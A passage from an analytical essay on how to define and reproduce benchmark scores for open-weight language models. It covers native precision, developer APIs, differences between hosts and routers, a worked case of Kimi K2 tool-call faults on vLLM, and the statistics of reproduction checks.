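### Highest precision and native precision

A full reference deployment specifies every setting, but people looking for a model's true score usually start with precision. One candidate for the reference is the score of the copy with the most bits per weight. This works well for a model trained and released in BF16. Rounding its weights to 4 bits loses information, so the 16-bit checkpoint is clearly the better reference.

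gpt-oss has no such original to download, because OpenAI released the model's expert weights only in their native MXFP4 format. Experts are parts of the network, of which the model uses only a few for each token, and they contain over 90% of gpt-oss's weights. According to *QATFactory* (2026), a paper on software for training low-precision models, MXFP4 stores weights in blocks of 32, with 4 bits for each weight and one shared 8-bit scale per block, which comes to 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight.

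Each 4-bit number in MXFP4 can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. Suppose a weight would ideally be 0.05 and the scale of its block is 1/64. In units of 1/64, the weight is 3.2, so MXFP4 stores a 3, which stands for 0.046875. Converting the checkpoint to BF16 makes it almost four times the size but doesn't change the numbers in it. BF16 represents 0.046875 exactly, so the weight keeps that value and doesn't return to 0.05.

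Kimi K2 Thinking raises the same problem with a different format, INT4. Moonshot explains how to unpack the weights into 8-bit or 16-bit formats but reports all its benchmark results in INT4. An evaluator who treated the 16-bit copy as the "full-precision" model would be testing a conversion of the original.

Users argued about this on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for Kimi K3. One objected to a release that kept "the actual fp 16 locked away", and another replied that with models like this, "the 4-bit version is the model". Moonshot used quantization-aware training, which rounds the weights during training as they will be rounded in the finished model, so that the model adapts to the rounding. Training software usually also keeps a more precise copy of each weight, because individual updates are too small to register in 4 bits. Such a copy of K3 may well have existed, but training adjusted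 it to work well after rounding. Its score without rounding, which nobody outside Moonshot can measure, could be higher or lower.

The second candidate, native precision, avoids these problems. The reference format is then MXFP4 for gpt-oss and K3, INT4 for K2 Thinking, and, according to Artificial Analysis' *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025), 8-bit FP8 for DeepSeek R1. Developers may choose a format for reasons that have little to do with quality. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggests that Moonshot may have chosen INT4 for K2 Thinking because older Nvidia chips don't support 4-bit floating-point numbers. That doesn't weaken the case for native precision, since the model adapted to the format regardless of why it was chosen.

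Native precision has to cover activations too, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it runs. *QATFactory* treats MXFP4 as a format for both weights and activations, while K3 combines 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations. K3's attention layers and some other components stay in higher precision, according to the technical report, which a user quotes in another discussion on Moonshot AI's page. "MXFP4" on a host's price list therefore does not fully describe the model's precision. The choice of precision is not always obvious to evaluators either. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, decided to serve GLM-5.2 in FP8 for its assessment.

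Measurements by NVIDIA (2026) show that native precision settles part of the question. NVIDIA converted K3's expert weights to NVFP4, a similar format with 4.5 bits per weight, reduced many of the attention weights from 16 to 8 bits, and tested both the original and the converted copy.

| Benchmark | Moonshot AI's model card, original | NVIDIA's test, original | NVIDIA's test, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
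| GPQA Diamond | 93.5 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| SciCode | 58.7 | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| AA-LCR | 74.7 | 74.4 | 74.9 |
| MMMU-Pro | 81.6 | 75.0 | 75.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 80.3 | 80.2 |

The conversion changed none of these scores by more than half a point. It lowered the score by 0.8 points on a sixth benchmark, which Moonshot's card does not include. But NVIDIA's score for the original is 8 points below Moonshot's on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and 6.6 points below on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions about images.

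NVIDIA doesn't explain these two gaps. Moonshot ran Terminal-Bench with its own Kimi Code harness, which may have raised its score. For agentic tasks, Moonshot also used a top-p of 1.0, which lets the model choose any token, while NVIDIA used 0.95, which excludes the least likely ones. NVIDIA's own page recommends 1.0 for such tasks. On MMMU-Pro, NVIDIA also limited answers to 65,536 tokens. Both companies tested the original checkpoint in its native format and still got clearly different scores. Native precision is the right choice for the precision entry in d\*, but it doesn't fully define the reference.

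### The developer's own API

A third candidate, which Epoch AI mentions, is the score that the developer's paid service achieves. It covers all the settings at once, and the developer should know better than anyone how to run its own model.

For gpt-oss, this score does not exist, because the models are available neither through OpenAI's API nor in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's help page. Yet OpenAI published a full set of benchmark scores for them, measured on a deployment it doesn't sell. A developer can evidently specify a reference without offering it as a service.

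A developer can change its own API at any time. Kimi K3 was available through Moonshot's API before the weights were public, and some of its published scores changed between Moonshot's launch post and the later model card. Its score on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of tool use, rose from 73.2 to 76.5, and its score on JobBench rose from 52.9 to 54.3. The other models' scores stayed the same on Toolathlon-Verified and almost the same on JobBench. Moonshot gave no reason in either document. It may have improved its service, changed the test settings, or rerun the tests and scored higher by chance. With a downloaded checkpoint, a researcher can at least rule out a change to the weights.

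Epoch AI notes that developers' own services often offer weaker data security guarantees than other hosts, so evaluators may not want to send them secret test questions.

The first-party API is itself a host. If its score is the model's score by definition, then a fault on the developer's servers makes the model worse, and there is no distinction between weights and hosting for that developer. The API is more useful as a check: if it does much better than an evaluator's own deployment on the same questions, the evaluator has good reason to look for a fault.

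### The best score of any correct host

The last candidate is the highest score that any correct deployment reaches. The idea is that faults lower a model's score, so the highest one is closest to what the weights can do. Fireworks made this kind of claim when it wrote that its fixes revealed the "true capabilities" of gpt-oss.

Some deviations raise scores, however. A host that secretly let the model search the web would do very well on Humanity's Last Exam, and one that combined eight attempts would do better than one that ran a single attempt. The definition excludes such hosts only if "correct" is already defined, which requires a specified deployment to compare them with. The evaluator can then measure the score under that deployment and doesn't need to search for the best host.

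Even if all the hosts are correct, taking the best one gives a score that is too high. Suppose 15 hosts run the same model equally well, and its true score is 80%. Each host gets one run, and chance moves the results with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Some hosts will land above 80% and some below. The best of them falls below 80% only if all 15 do, which happens about once in 33,000 tries. On average, the best score is

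80 + 1.7 × c₁₅ ≈ 80 + 1.7 × 1.74 ≈ 83%,

where c₁₅ is the average size of the largest of 15 random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. So the best host overstates the truth by about 3 points, although it is no better than the others. In about three cases out of ten, the overstatement is more than 3.4 points.

The bias grows with the number of hosts and shrinks with the number of runs:

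| Number of identical hosts | Average overstatement, one run each | Average overstatement, 16 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 points | 0.2 points |
| 8 | 2.4 points | 0.6 points |
| 15 | 3.0 points | 0.7 points |
| 20 | 3.2 points | 0.8 points |

A popular model with 20 hosts would therefore appear about 3 points better than an equally good model with only one. Picking the best score across harnesses can have the same effect. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Moonshot's model card compares K3's score in Kimi Code with the best score each other model got across several harnesses. This slightly favours the competitors, partly because some harnesses suit them better and partly because of luck.

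An evaluator can remove the luck by choosing the best host from one set of runs and measuring its score on a new set. In the example, the new runs would average 80% again.

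## The case that the score belongs to the service users get

A customer who buys access to gpt-oss-120b from a host never uses the deployment on which OpenAI measured 80.1% on GPQA Diamond. For this customer, OpenAI's number is only a forecast. The case for served scores starts from there:

1. People look up a model's score to predict how good the answers they get will be.
2. Most people who use large open models get their answers from a host.
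3. The host's deployment produces those answers.
4. So the score that matters is the served score.

Step 2 is hard to check, because people who run weights on their own machines leave no public record of it. It is plausible for the largest models, because few people have the 64 chips that Moonshot AI recommends for Kimi K3. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses usage data from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure and reports rapid growth in the number of companies selling access to models, driven by open-source entrants. Step 2 often fails for models small enough to run on a laptop, but the argument then needs only a small change, because the laptop is the deployment that matters.

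Step 1 is true of buyers but not of everyone who reads a score. A researcher comparing two training methods wants to know about the weights, and bad hosting would only make them harder to assess.

Even for buyers, the argument establishes only which score to consult, not which score is the model's. A model with 20 endpoints has 20 served scores, so anyone who wants a single one has to combine them into a typical served score. The stricter alternative is to say that only services have scores. That is close to the view in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* and in the Token Arena paper by Gao and colleagues, which both argue that a model's name is not enough to describe what a customer buys.

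### What counts as one service

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* comes from the team behind AI Ping, a Chinese service that monitors hosts and routes requests among them. The paper defines a service by eight items, (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t). Some can change a benchmark score, and others matter to customers for different reasons.

| Item | Meaning | Effect on a benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
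| v | Model variant or checkpoint label | Direct |
| p | Provider (the host) | Through its deployment |
| π | Protocol, the format of requests and replies | Can be large, as with MiniMax M2 |
| W | Context length that the host really supports | Large on long documents |
| C | Prices | None |
| L | Spread of response times and speeds | Only if the evaluator sets a time limit |
| R | Reliability, and how clearly the host reports errors | Depends on how the evaluator counts failures |
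| t | Time of measurement | Any change the host has made |

The study tested protocols at 18 hosts. On average, 12.2 of them offered a given model in OpenAI's format and only 3.6 in Anthropic's, so an application that relies on Anthropic's format to send reasoning back has far fewer hosts to choose from. Some hosts also responded to failed requests with a success code and an empty reply, which software can't distinguish from an empty answer.

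Gao and colleagues define an endpoint by provider, model, SKU, precision, decoding and region. An SKU, or stock-keeping unit, is one product in a seller's range, such as a "Turbo" version. The definition needs the SKU because pinning a host is not always enough to get a score for one service. OpenRouter's *Models & Routing* explains that a request pinned to "deepinfra" can go to DeepInfra's default endpoint or its turbo endpoint, so an evaluator who wants only the turbo endpoint has to ask for "deepinfra/turbo". The definition omits time, which also has to be recorded.

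The served score of an endpoint e identified in this way is S(e, t, h). The weights w no longer appear in the formula because a customer can't see which files the host loaded. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* warns that a host may have quantized or fine-tuned the model it advertises. It recommends sending the same prompts to the endpoint and to a reference implementation, then testing statistically whether the two sets of replies could come from the same source. So anyone who wants to attribute a served score to gpt-oss-120b still needs a reference deployment.

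Both papers are better sources for definitions than for evidence about answer quality. The AI Ping researchers disclose a conflict of interest. Several of them work for the company whose service supplied the data, and a routing business gains if customers believe that hosts differ. They measured price, speed, context length, protocols and errors, but not whether answers were right. They calculate that routing about 1.5 million Qwen3-32B requests to other hosts cost 37.8% less than the official price, but caution that this does not prove the cheaper answers were as good.

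Gao and colleagues measured accuracy, but their numbers are unreliable. They report the largest gap between gpt-oss-120b endpoints on AIME 2025 as 12.5 points in their list of contributions but 9.5 points in their results. The best endpoint scored 51.0%, close to OpenAI's own score at low reasoning effort and far below what Artificial Analysis measured on most hosts at high effort. They also judge each endpoint's faithfulness by comparing it with a Cerebras endpoint they label BF16, although OpenAI released most of the model in 4-bit.

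### One market, five typical scores

Suppose a model has a reference score of 90 and four hosts, all with invented figures:

| Host | Served score | Share of traffic | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 50% | $3 |
| B | 87 | 20% | $3 |
| C | 80 | 25% | $2 |
| D | 60 | 5% | $1 |

The traffic-weighted mean multiplies each score by the host's share of requests:

0.50 × 89 + 0.20 × 87 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.05 × 60 = 84.9.

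But there are other ways to define the typical score, and each is right for someone.

| Typical score | Value | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic-weighted mean | 84.9 | Someone who wants to know how good the model's answers are across all its users |
| Median host | 83.5 | Someone who wants to know how an ordinary host does, without one very bad host affecting the result |
| Plain mean | 79 | A customer who picks a host blindly |
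| Mean under price-based routing | 67.6 | A customer who names only the model and lets a router choose |
| Cheapest host | 60 | A customer who always takes the lowest price |

The fourth value uses the default rule in OpenRouter's documentation. The router first sets aside hosts that had significant outages in the last 30 seconds, then chooses among the cheapest of the rest, with odds proportional to 1/price². A host that charges $1 is nine times as likely to get a request as one that charges $3. If all four hosts are candidates, the odds are 4 : 4 : 9 : 36, so D gets 36 of every 53 requests and the average score is 67.6. D can still have only 5% of the whole market if most customers buy from hosts directly.

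These summaries can also change even when no host gets better or worse. If D closes and its customers spread over the other hosts in proportion to their size, the traffic-weighted mean rises to 86.2, the plain mean to 85.3 and the median to 87. If D stays and three new hosts open that also score 60 but attract no customers, the plain mean drops from 79 to 71 and the median from 83.5 to 60, while the traffic-weighted mean stays at 84.9.

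That makes the traffic-weighted mean the best measure of what users get, but someone still has to decide what to count as traffic. If a single company's overnight job makes up 40 of A's 50 percentage points, the mean over the remaining requests is 82.2. Counting customers or tokens instead of requests would each give a different mean.

### What is known about real markets

Nobody seems to have published the data needed to calculate this mean for a real model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* reports shares of requests by model family (32.0% of the requests shown for the largest family and 87.4% for the top five), but does not break down any single model's requests by host. OpenRouter could calculate the mean for its own customers, because it sees where their requests go and also tests hosts.

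*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides public data on both price and quality. It tested the hosts of six open models from 2024 and 2025 through a router, pinning each request to one host. For the same model, the most expensive host charged up to 8.8 times as much as the cheapest. The AI Ping study found most listed prices for popular models within 5% of the official price, but about 89% of its requests came from China, so it may describe a different market.

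More expensive hosts tended to be faster but not more accurate. On larger tests covering more models, He and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between price and other measures, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when two rankings are unrelated. The median was −0.61 for response time, meaning that expensive hosts responded faster, and +0.05 for accuracy. The accuracy figure moved to −0.22 when they used their earliest measurements instead of the latest, so the results show no clear relationship between price and accuracy.

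Llama 3.3 70B is the most extreme case. DeepInfra was its cheapest host, at $0.21 per million tokens, and Cloudflare charged $1.27.

| Test | Range over all hosts | DeepInfra | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics, 150 questions) | 56–96% | 96% | 56% |
| HumanEval (short programs, 100 tasks) | 63–84% | 84% | 63% |
| MMLU (knowledge questions, 150 questions) | 78–84% | 81% | 78% |

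A buyer who saw only the MMLU scores would have thought the two hosts about equal, since a 3-point difference on 150 questions is well within chance. A single test therefore cannot measure an endpoint's general quality, even at one point in time. An output limit that was too low could produce this pattern, because mathematics and programming problems need longer answers than multiple-choice questions. He and colleagues did not try to find the cause, and argue that customers only need to know how an endpoint behaves.

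Most hosts were much closer together than this. On the smaller tests, the researchers compared ways of choosing a host across 18 combinations of model and task. Average accuracy was 91% with the cheapest host, 92% with either a random host or the most expensive one, and 95% with the most accurate. All hosts scored exactly the same in half of the combinations, but the cheapest was more than five points below the best in 5 of the 18. So a host like D is possible, but choosing by price loses more accuracy in the invented market than it did on average in these real ones.

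### Scores that go out of date

A host can change its software the day after an evaluator tests it, so the score for the hosted service may soon be out of date. The reference score stays correct as long as anyone has the weights and can rebuild the deployment, which seems a good reason to prefer it.

He and colleagues repeated their measurements after 13 and 43 days. Each time, they looked for the cheapest host that was reliably available and within five points of the most accurate one. The choice changed in 4 of 17 cases by day 13 and in 2 of 18 between then and day 43. Only one of these six changes happened because a host's answers got worse. The others were due to availability, rate limits, and a host that left the market. Answer quality was therefore fairly stable over six weeks, as far as small tests could show.

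When a host gets worse, the damage depends on how soon someone tests it again. In a simulation by He and colleagues, a buyer's host degraded between tests. When the buyer retested all hosts every 100 requests, 3.7% of requests went to a host below the quality floor, compared with 38.6% when the buyer retested every 1,600 requests. Testing every 100 requests cost $1,740, while testing every 1,600 cost $139. The researchers designed the simulation to be difficult, so it is better evidence of this trade-off than of how often real hosts fail.

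An evaluator can deal with much of this by dating each score and repeating the test. The reference score stays at 90 only because it doesn't describe any host, and it was 30 points too high for D's customers from the day the developer published it.

More seriously, a host could recognise a well-known benchmark and give those requests better service than its customers get. The served score would then misrepresent that service even on the day of the test. Gao and colleagues try to prevent this by changing their speed-test prompts every day, adding prompts that appear in no public test, and sending requests from machines that do not identify themselves, but public benchmark questions remain easy to recognise.

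### Who is responsible for a low score

If D uses the wrong chat template, the model's typical served score falls because of a mistake its developer didn't make. It would be unfair to rank developers by a score that their least careful hosts can lower.

This is a good reason to publish the reference score as well. The difference between the two shows how much users lose through hosting, and the traffic shares show where they lose it. In the invented market, users lose 90 − 84.9 = 5.1 points:

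| Host | Points below the reference | Share of traffic | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| B | 3 | 20% | 0.6 |
| C | 10 | 25% | 2.5 |
| D | 30 | 5% | 1.5 |

D is by far the worst host, but C does more harm because it gets five times as many requests. Fixing C would help users more than shutting D down.

The developer is sometimes partly responsible too. MiniMax M2 lost 23 points on tau²-bench when it didn't get its earlier reasoning back, and many services don't support returning it. Another model might have the same reference score and lose nothing in the same services. The second model would be better for users, but they couldn't tell that from the reference scores.

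Developers can do a lot to help hosts serve their models well. They can test their chat templates and reference code before release, work with the makers of inference engines, and publish tests for hosts, as OpenAI and Moonshot AI have done. They can release a model that already runs in 4-bit, so hosts have less reason to quantize it further. They can sell access themselves, which gives customers at least one service whose operator knows the model well. But a developer can't make a host buy more chips or install an update, and once the weights are public under a permissive licence, it can't easily stop a bad host from serving them. It is fair to hold developers responsible for how easy their models are to host, but not for every host's mistakes.

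The evaluator can be at fault too. In an early run, He and colleagues allowed too few output tokens, which cut off the model's reasoning and made a strong model look badly degraded. They corrected this before the experiments they report. Otherwise, they would have blamed the hosts for the effect of their own setting.

### The careful buyer

A careful buyer would avoid C and D and get 89 from A, only one point below the reference. If everyone did this, the reference score would be a good forecast and served scores would add little information.

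But the careful buyer needs served scores to know that A is the good host. Price doesn't help much, and neither does the advertised precision, since He and colleagues report that endpoints with the same precision label can differ sharply in accuracy. Without published scores, buyers have to run tests themselves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two hosts at the usual 5% significance level, a buyer needs about

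m = 7.84 × ( s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂) ) / (s₁ − s₂)²

answers from each host. That is about 30 answers to tell A from D, 250 to tell A from C, and 4,100 to tell A from B. Avoiding a terrible host is therefore cheap, while finding the very best one is rarely worth the cost. The Llama results suggest that a buyer should also repeat the test for each kind of task.

Software can do some of this work. For 36 hours, He and colleagues ran a program that chose among 12 hosts of Llama 3.3 70B and switched to a cheaper host only after that host had passed a test. The program started with a host that charged $1.04 per million tokens and moved to one that charged $0.21. It served 538 requests, 88.3% of them correctly, and used another 130 for testing. Including the cost of the tests, it saved 57% compared with staying at the first host. No host degraded during the run, so the run did not show whether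 the program would have noticed degradation in time.

Many users never choose a host, and someone using an app may not know which company runs the model behind it. Hermes Agent, a program from Nous Research that carries out tasks with a language model, leaves the choice to the routing service OpenRouter unless the user changes the setting. Infron's *Inference Provider Routing* describes another router that balances speed, response time and price by default, and the description does not mention answer quality. In the AI Ping study, 77.1% of default routing configurations put performance first, meaning speed.

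When a request includes tools, OpenRouter by default reorders the hosts by speed, by how reliably they complete tool calls, and by its own benchmark results. OpenRouter reports that this notably improves tau-bench results, but its documentation gives no numbers. Customers who explicitly sort by price turn the feature off. Two people who request the same model can therefore get different hosts if only one of them attaches a tool.

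An evaluator and a customer can send the same question through OpenRouter and reach different hosts. If a request sets a maximum number of output tokens, OpenRouter sends it only to hosts that support replies of that length. An evaluator who asks for the 32,000 or more tokens that gpt-oss-120b needs on GPQA Diamond therefore avoids hosts that advertise lower limits. A customer who doesn't set a maximum can still be sent to one of those hosts.

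## What it takes to reproduce a published score

Suppose an evaluator runs gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond and gets 72%, although OpenAI published 80.1%. Saying that OpenAI's score does not reproduce could mean any of three things. In the table, "stack" means the deployment and the harness together.

| Claim | If it holds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition: the same stack gives the same score | The developer recorded everything that matters about its setup | Something that affects the score is missing from the record |
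| Transfer: a different, correct stack gives the same score | The score does not depend on the developer's own software | One of the stacks has a fault, or the developer's stack does something that the release leaves out |
| Delivery: a customer can get the score from a host | At least one endpoint served the model well that day | The host, the route to it or the customer's settings lowered the score, and the published figure may still be right |

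Repeating an evaluation seldom gives exactly the same score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), joint guidance from nine countries and the European Union, warns that answers vary even at temperature zero. Reproducing a score therefore has to mean matching it within run-to-run noise. Even an exact match between runs doesn't show that the setup was correct, since a stack with a broken chat template will give the same low score every time.

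Outsiders can try to repeat a score only if the developer describes its whole stack, so they mostly test whether the score transfers to another stack. When it doesn't, the cause can be hard to find. NVIDIA's score for Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was 8 points below Moonshot AI's, and neither company has explained why. Someone did find the causes of a failed transfer for an earlier model, Kimi K2.

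### Kimi K2 on vLLM

A tester writing on vLLM's blog ran Kimi K2 0905 on vLLM 0.11.0 and sent it the 4,000 requests from Moonshot's K2 Vendor Verifier. The same requests had produced 1,286 valid tool calls on Moonshot's standard endpoint. On vLLM, the model made 248 tool calls, 30 of which had format errors, leaving 218 valid calls, or 17% of Moonshot's number.

To find the cause, the tester built the prompts separately with the model's own template code and sent them to a simpler vLLM interface that passes text straight to the model. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault had to be in how vLLM applied the template. Kimi's template code has an option that adds the marker for the start of the assistant's reply, but the released version accepted it only through a catch-all for extra settings. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the options that the code lists by name, so it dropped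 this one without a warning. The prompt then stopped after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation as plain text. Moonshot fixed this by listing the option in the model's configuration file, and the tester proposed a change to vLLM that lets standard template options through.

The next fault appeared only in conversations with earlier tool calls. When a message contained only a tool call, its text field was an empty string, which vLLM converted into a list with one empty item. The template was written for strings, so it printed the list into the prompt, including the brackets and quotation marks. Moonshot changed the template to handle both strings and lists.

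The third fault involved the ID that the model writes for each tool call. Kimi K2's format is "functions.search:2", but the model sometimes wrote "search:2". vLLM's parser required the dot, so it discarded these otherwise valid calls. The Kimi team explained that the model tends to do this when it imitates IDs from another system earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's own API avoids the problem by renaming all old IDs before the model reads them, and the team advises hosts to do the same.

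| Fault | Released template | Engine | Model's own output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marker for the reply | Did not list the option by name | Dropped the unlisted option | Only a consequence of the bad prompt |
| Empty text printed as a list | Could not handle a list | Turned the string into a list | None |
| Tool calls discarded | None | Parser accepted only one ID format | Wrote IDs in the wrong format |
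| Calls to unavailable tools (still unsolved) | None | Could not block them | Called tools that the request did not offer |

After the fixes, the model made 1,325 tool calls on vLLM, 1,007 of them valid. The post's text gives 971 valid calls and 316 errors instead, perhaps from another run. By either count, valid calls had more than quadrupled, but about a quarter of all calls still failed.

The F1 score against Moonshot's API was 83.57%. The precision and recall figures in the post imply that both services called a tool on about 1,086 requests, vLLM alone on 239, and Moonshot's API alone on 188. Some of this disagreement is chance, because the model samples its answers. The post doesn't compare Moonshot's API with itself, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap is a fault. The post also lists an "overall success rate" of 99.925%, but this counts only whether requests completed (3,997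 of 4,000 did), so a host could truthfully advertise that figure even if a quarter of its tool calls were unusable.

Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's API prevents these with a component called the Enforcer, which stops the model from generating tokens for those tools. vLLM had no equivalent at the time. Moonshot's record of zero format errors therefore came from the weights, the Enforcer and a program that renames IDs. It is an accurate score for the model as served by Moonshot's API, but nobody could have reproduced it from the released files alone.

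### Wrong settings, bad hosts and different prompts

The first vLLM results were so bad that a fault was obvious. Smaller shortfalls are harder to interpret, and the person running the test may have caused them. In April 2026, Moonshot AI released a broader set of checks, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, together with its model Kimi K2.6. Because wrong sampling settings had caused many of the odd scores that users reported, Moonshot had already fixed the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 for thinking mode on its own API, which also checks that the user's software sends earlier reasoning back. For other deployments, it published reference settings and scores:

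| Benchmark | Temperature | Top-p | Maximum tokens | Score on Moonshot's API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench (reading text in images) | 1.0 | 0.95 | 16,384 | 91.0 |
| AIME 2025, average of 32 runs | 1.0 | 0.95 | 98,304 | 98.4 |
| MMMU-Pro Vision | 1.0 | 0.95 | 65,536 | 78.8 |

An evaluator who sets the temperature to 0 out of habit, or allows only 32,000 tokens on AIME, is running a different test from Moonshot's, so a low score may not be the host's fault.

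The verifier first checks whether a host prevents such mistakes. According to EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, it sends requests with correct and incorrect values for the temperature and other fixed settings, and the host passes if it accepts the correct values and rejects the incorrect ones. A host that fails may still run the model correctly for customers who choose the right settings.

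Wrong settings did not explain all the differences. On a test that Moonshot calls LiveBenchmark, a third-party API differed starkly from Moonshot's own, and further testing showed similar differences at many hosts. Moonshot gives no figures for these differences.

Prompts can cause similar gaps. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports scores of 98.6%, 95.5% and 97.8% on three mathematics tests. CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and used a prompt recommended by Z.ai, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score in a fixed format. Without this prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. Someone who tested a hosted copy of the model on the same problems with a plain prompt might get about 90% and conclude that the host had quantized it badly.

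CAISI doesn't explain the effect. The fixed format may make the answer easier for the grader to find, in which case the model solved the problems with or without it, or it may lead the model to work more carefully. Reading some of the failed replies would probably show which. Epoch AI found no clear effect when it varied the prompt for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, so a prompt change that is harmless for one model and benchmark may still affect scores for another.

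Published scores are not generally unreliable, however. Epoch AI compared GPQA Diamond scores reported for eight developers' models with the results of its own runs:

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
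| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used another evaluator's result that Mistral endorsed. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically.

The test could not have detected small overstatements. Epoch AI's standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so a difference had to reach about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. These standard errors include variation from which questions were chosen, which largely cancels out in this comparison. If Meta and Epoch AI had each averaged 16 runs, the 2.8-point difference for Llama 4 Maverick would probably have been too large to attribute to chance. On average, the reported scores were only 0.7 points higher than Epoch AI's, so the comparison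 is good evidence against large overstatements.

GPQA Diamond is also one of the easier benchmarks to reproduce, since each question needs only a one-letter reply and no tools. Agreement is less common across benchmarks in general. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results and found 181 groups in which different organisations had reported the same metric. In 94 of these groups, the scores diverged by more than 5%. The share was only 7.2% among all model-benchmark pairs with results from more than one party, whether or not the parties belonged to separate organisations. Some of these disagreements may be due to chance, since the 5% threshold doesn't account for sampling noise.

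### How small a fault a check can find

A reproduction check re-measures a published score on one's own deployment before running new tests, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2. It can detect only faults that change the score by more than its normal variation between runs.

If the model has a chance p_i of getting question i right, a single answer to that question has a variance of p_i(1 − p_i). This is 0 for a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and 0.25 for one that it gets right half the time. Let v be the average over all questions. With n questions and m runs, the run-to-run standard error of the score is

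SE = √( v / (n × m) ).

Assume that v is 0.06 on GPQA Diamond. This would be the case if the model were right half the time on 48 of the 198 questions and always gave the same result on the other 150. The standard error of one run is then √(0.06 / 198), or 1.7 points. For two hosts with 16 runs each, chance will rarely produce a gap larger than

1.96 × √( 2 × 0.06 / (198 × 16) ) ≈ 1.2 points.

The simpler formula used earlier to compare hosts overstates the noise, giving about 2 points for the same number of answers at a score of 80%.

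A true gap of 1.2 points would still go undetected about half the time, because chance can make the measured gap smaller as well as larger. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detection can rely on the check only for larger gaps:

| Runs on each deployment | Smallest significant gap | True gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 points | 6.9 points |
| 4 | 2.4 points | 3.4 points |
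| 16 | 1.2 points | 1.7 points |
| 64 | 0.6 points | 0.9 points |

These figures require repeated runs by both the developer and the evaluator. If the developer's published score comes from a single run, a gap below 3.4 points could be due to noise in that run alone, however many times the evaluator runs the test. Anyone checking a published score therefore needs to know how many runs it came from.

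The confidence interval that evaluators normally report is the range of scores to expect on a different set of similar questions, so it is the wrong one for checking whether a score can be reproduced on the same questions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry ministry, ISED, gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right and has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. If another deployment averages 76% over 16 runs of the same 100 questions, its score is inside that interval. But if v is again 0.06, the gap between the two scores is nearly three standard errors and very likely real.

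A check can also pass because it was too small to detect a gap. To avoid this, an evaluator can decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable, say 2 points, and pass the deployment only if the whole confidence interval for the gap is within 2 points of zero. With 16 runs on each side, the measured gap must be 0.8 points or less. With one run on each side, the interval extends 4.8 points in each direction, so no deployment can pass.

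By this standard, the advice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is too weak. The network advises evaluators to look for degraded serving by running an exploratory set of about two to five items and checking that the results are broadly consistent with published scores. If a fault lowers a deployment's accuracy from 95% to 80%, it will still get all five items right about one time in three, while a sound deployment will miss at least one about one time in four. Five items are enough to notice that a model has stopped calling tools, but too few to detect a bad quantization.

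A benchmark that is too easy for comparing models may be the best one for checking a deployment, because scores near 100% vary little. Kimi K2.6 scores 98.4% on AIME 2025, so with 32 runs of the 30 problems on each side of the comparison, a drop of about 1.1 points would be statistically significant. However, a model may still solve easy problems when a fault has made it slightly worse, so it is worth including some hard ones as well.

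Results for individual questions can also help evaluators find the cause. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends running each task several times and reporting how much the results vary, because a system that always fails the same tasks is easier to fix than one that fails unpredictably. If a host fails the same ten questions in every run and the reference deployment solves them, the evaluator can look for what those questions have in common, such as long answers. NIST, the US standards institute that CAISI belongs to, has published a statistical method that separates the sources of variation and estimates each question's difficulty.

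An evaluator can detect some faults without statistics. The chat template should turn the same conversation into the same tokens every time, so the evaluator can compare the tokens on two deployments directly. vLLM's post recommends this for the subtlest problems. Comparing the tokens for a single suitable conversation would have revealed both the missing reply marker and the badly printed list.

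### Passing on short questions is not enough for agents

If the tester had fixed only the missing reply marker in Kimi K2, the deployment could have matched Moonshot's score on GPQA Diamond, because the other two faults occur only when a conversation contains tool calls. An agent that looked something up and then continued working would still have run into those faults.

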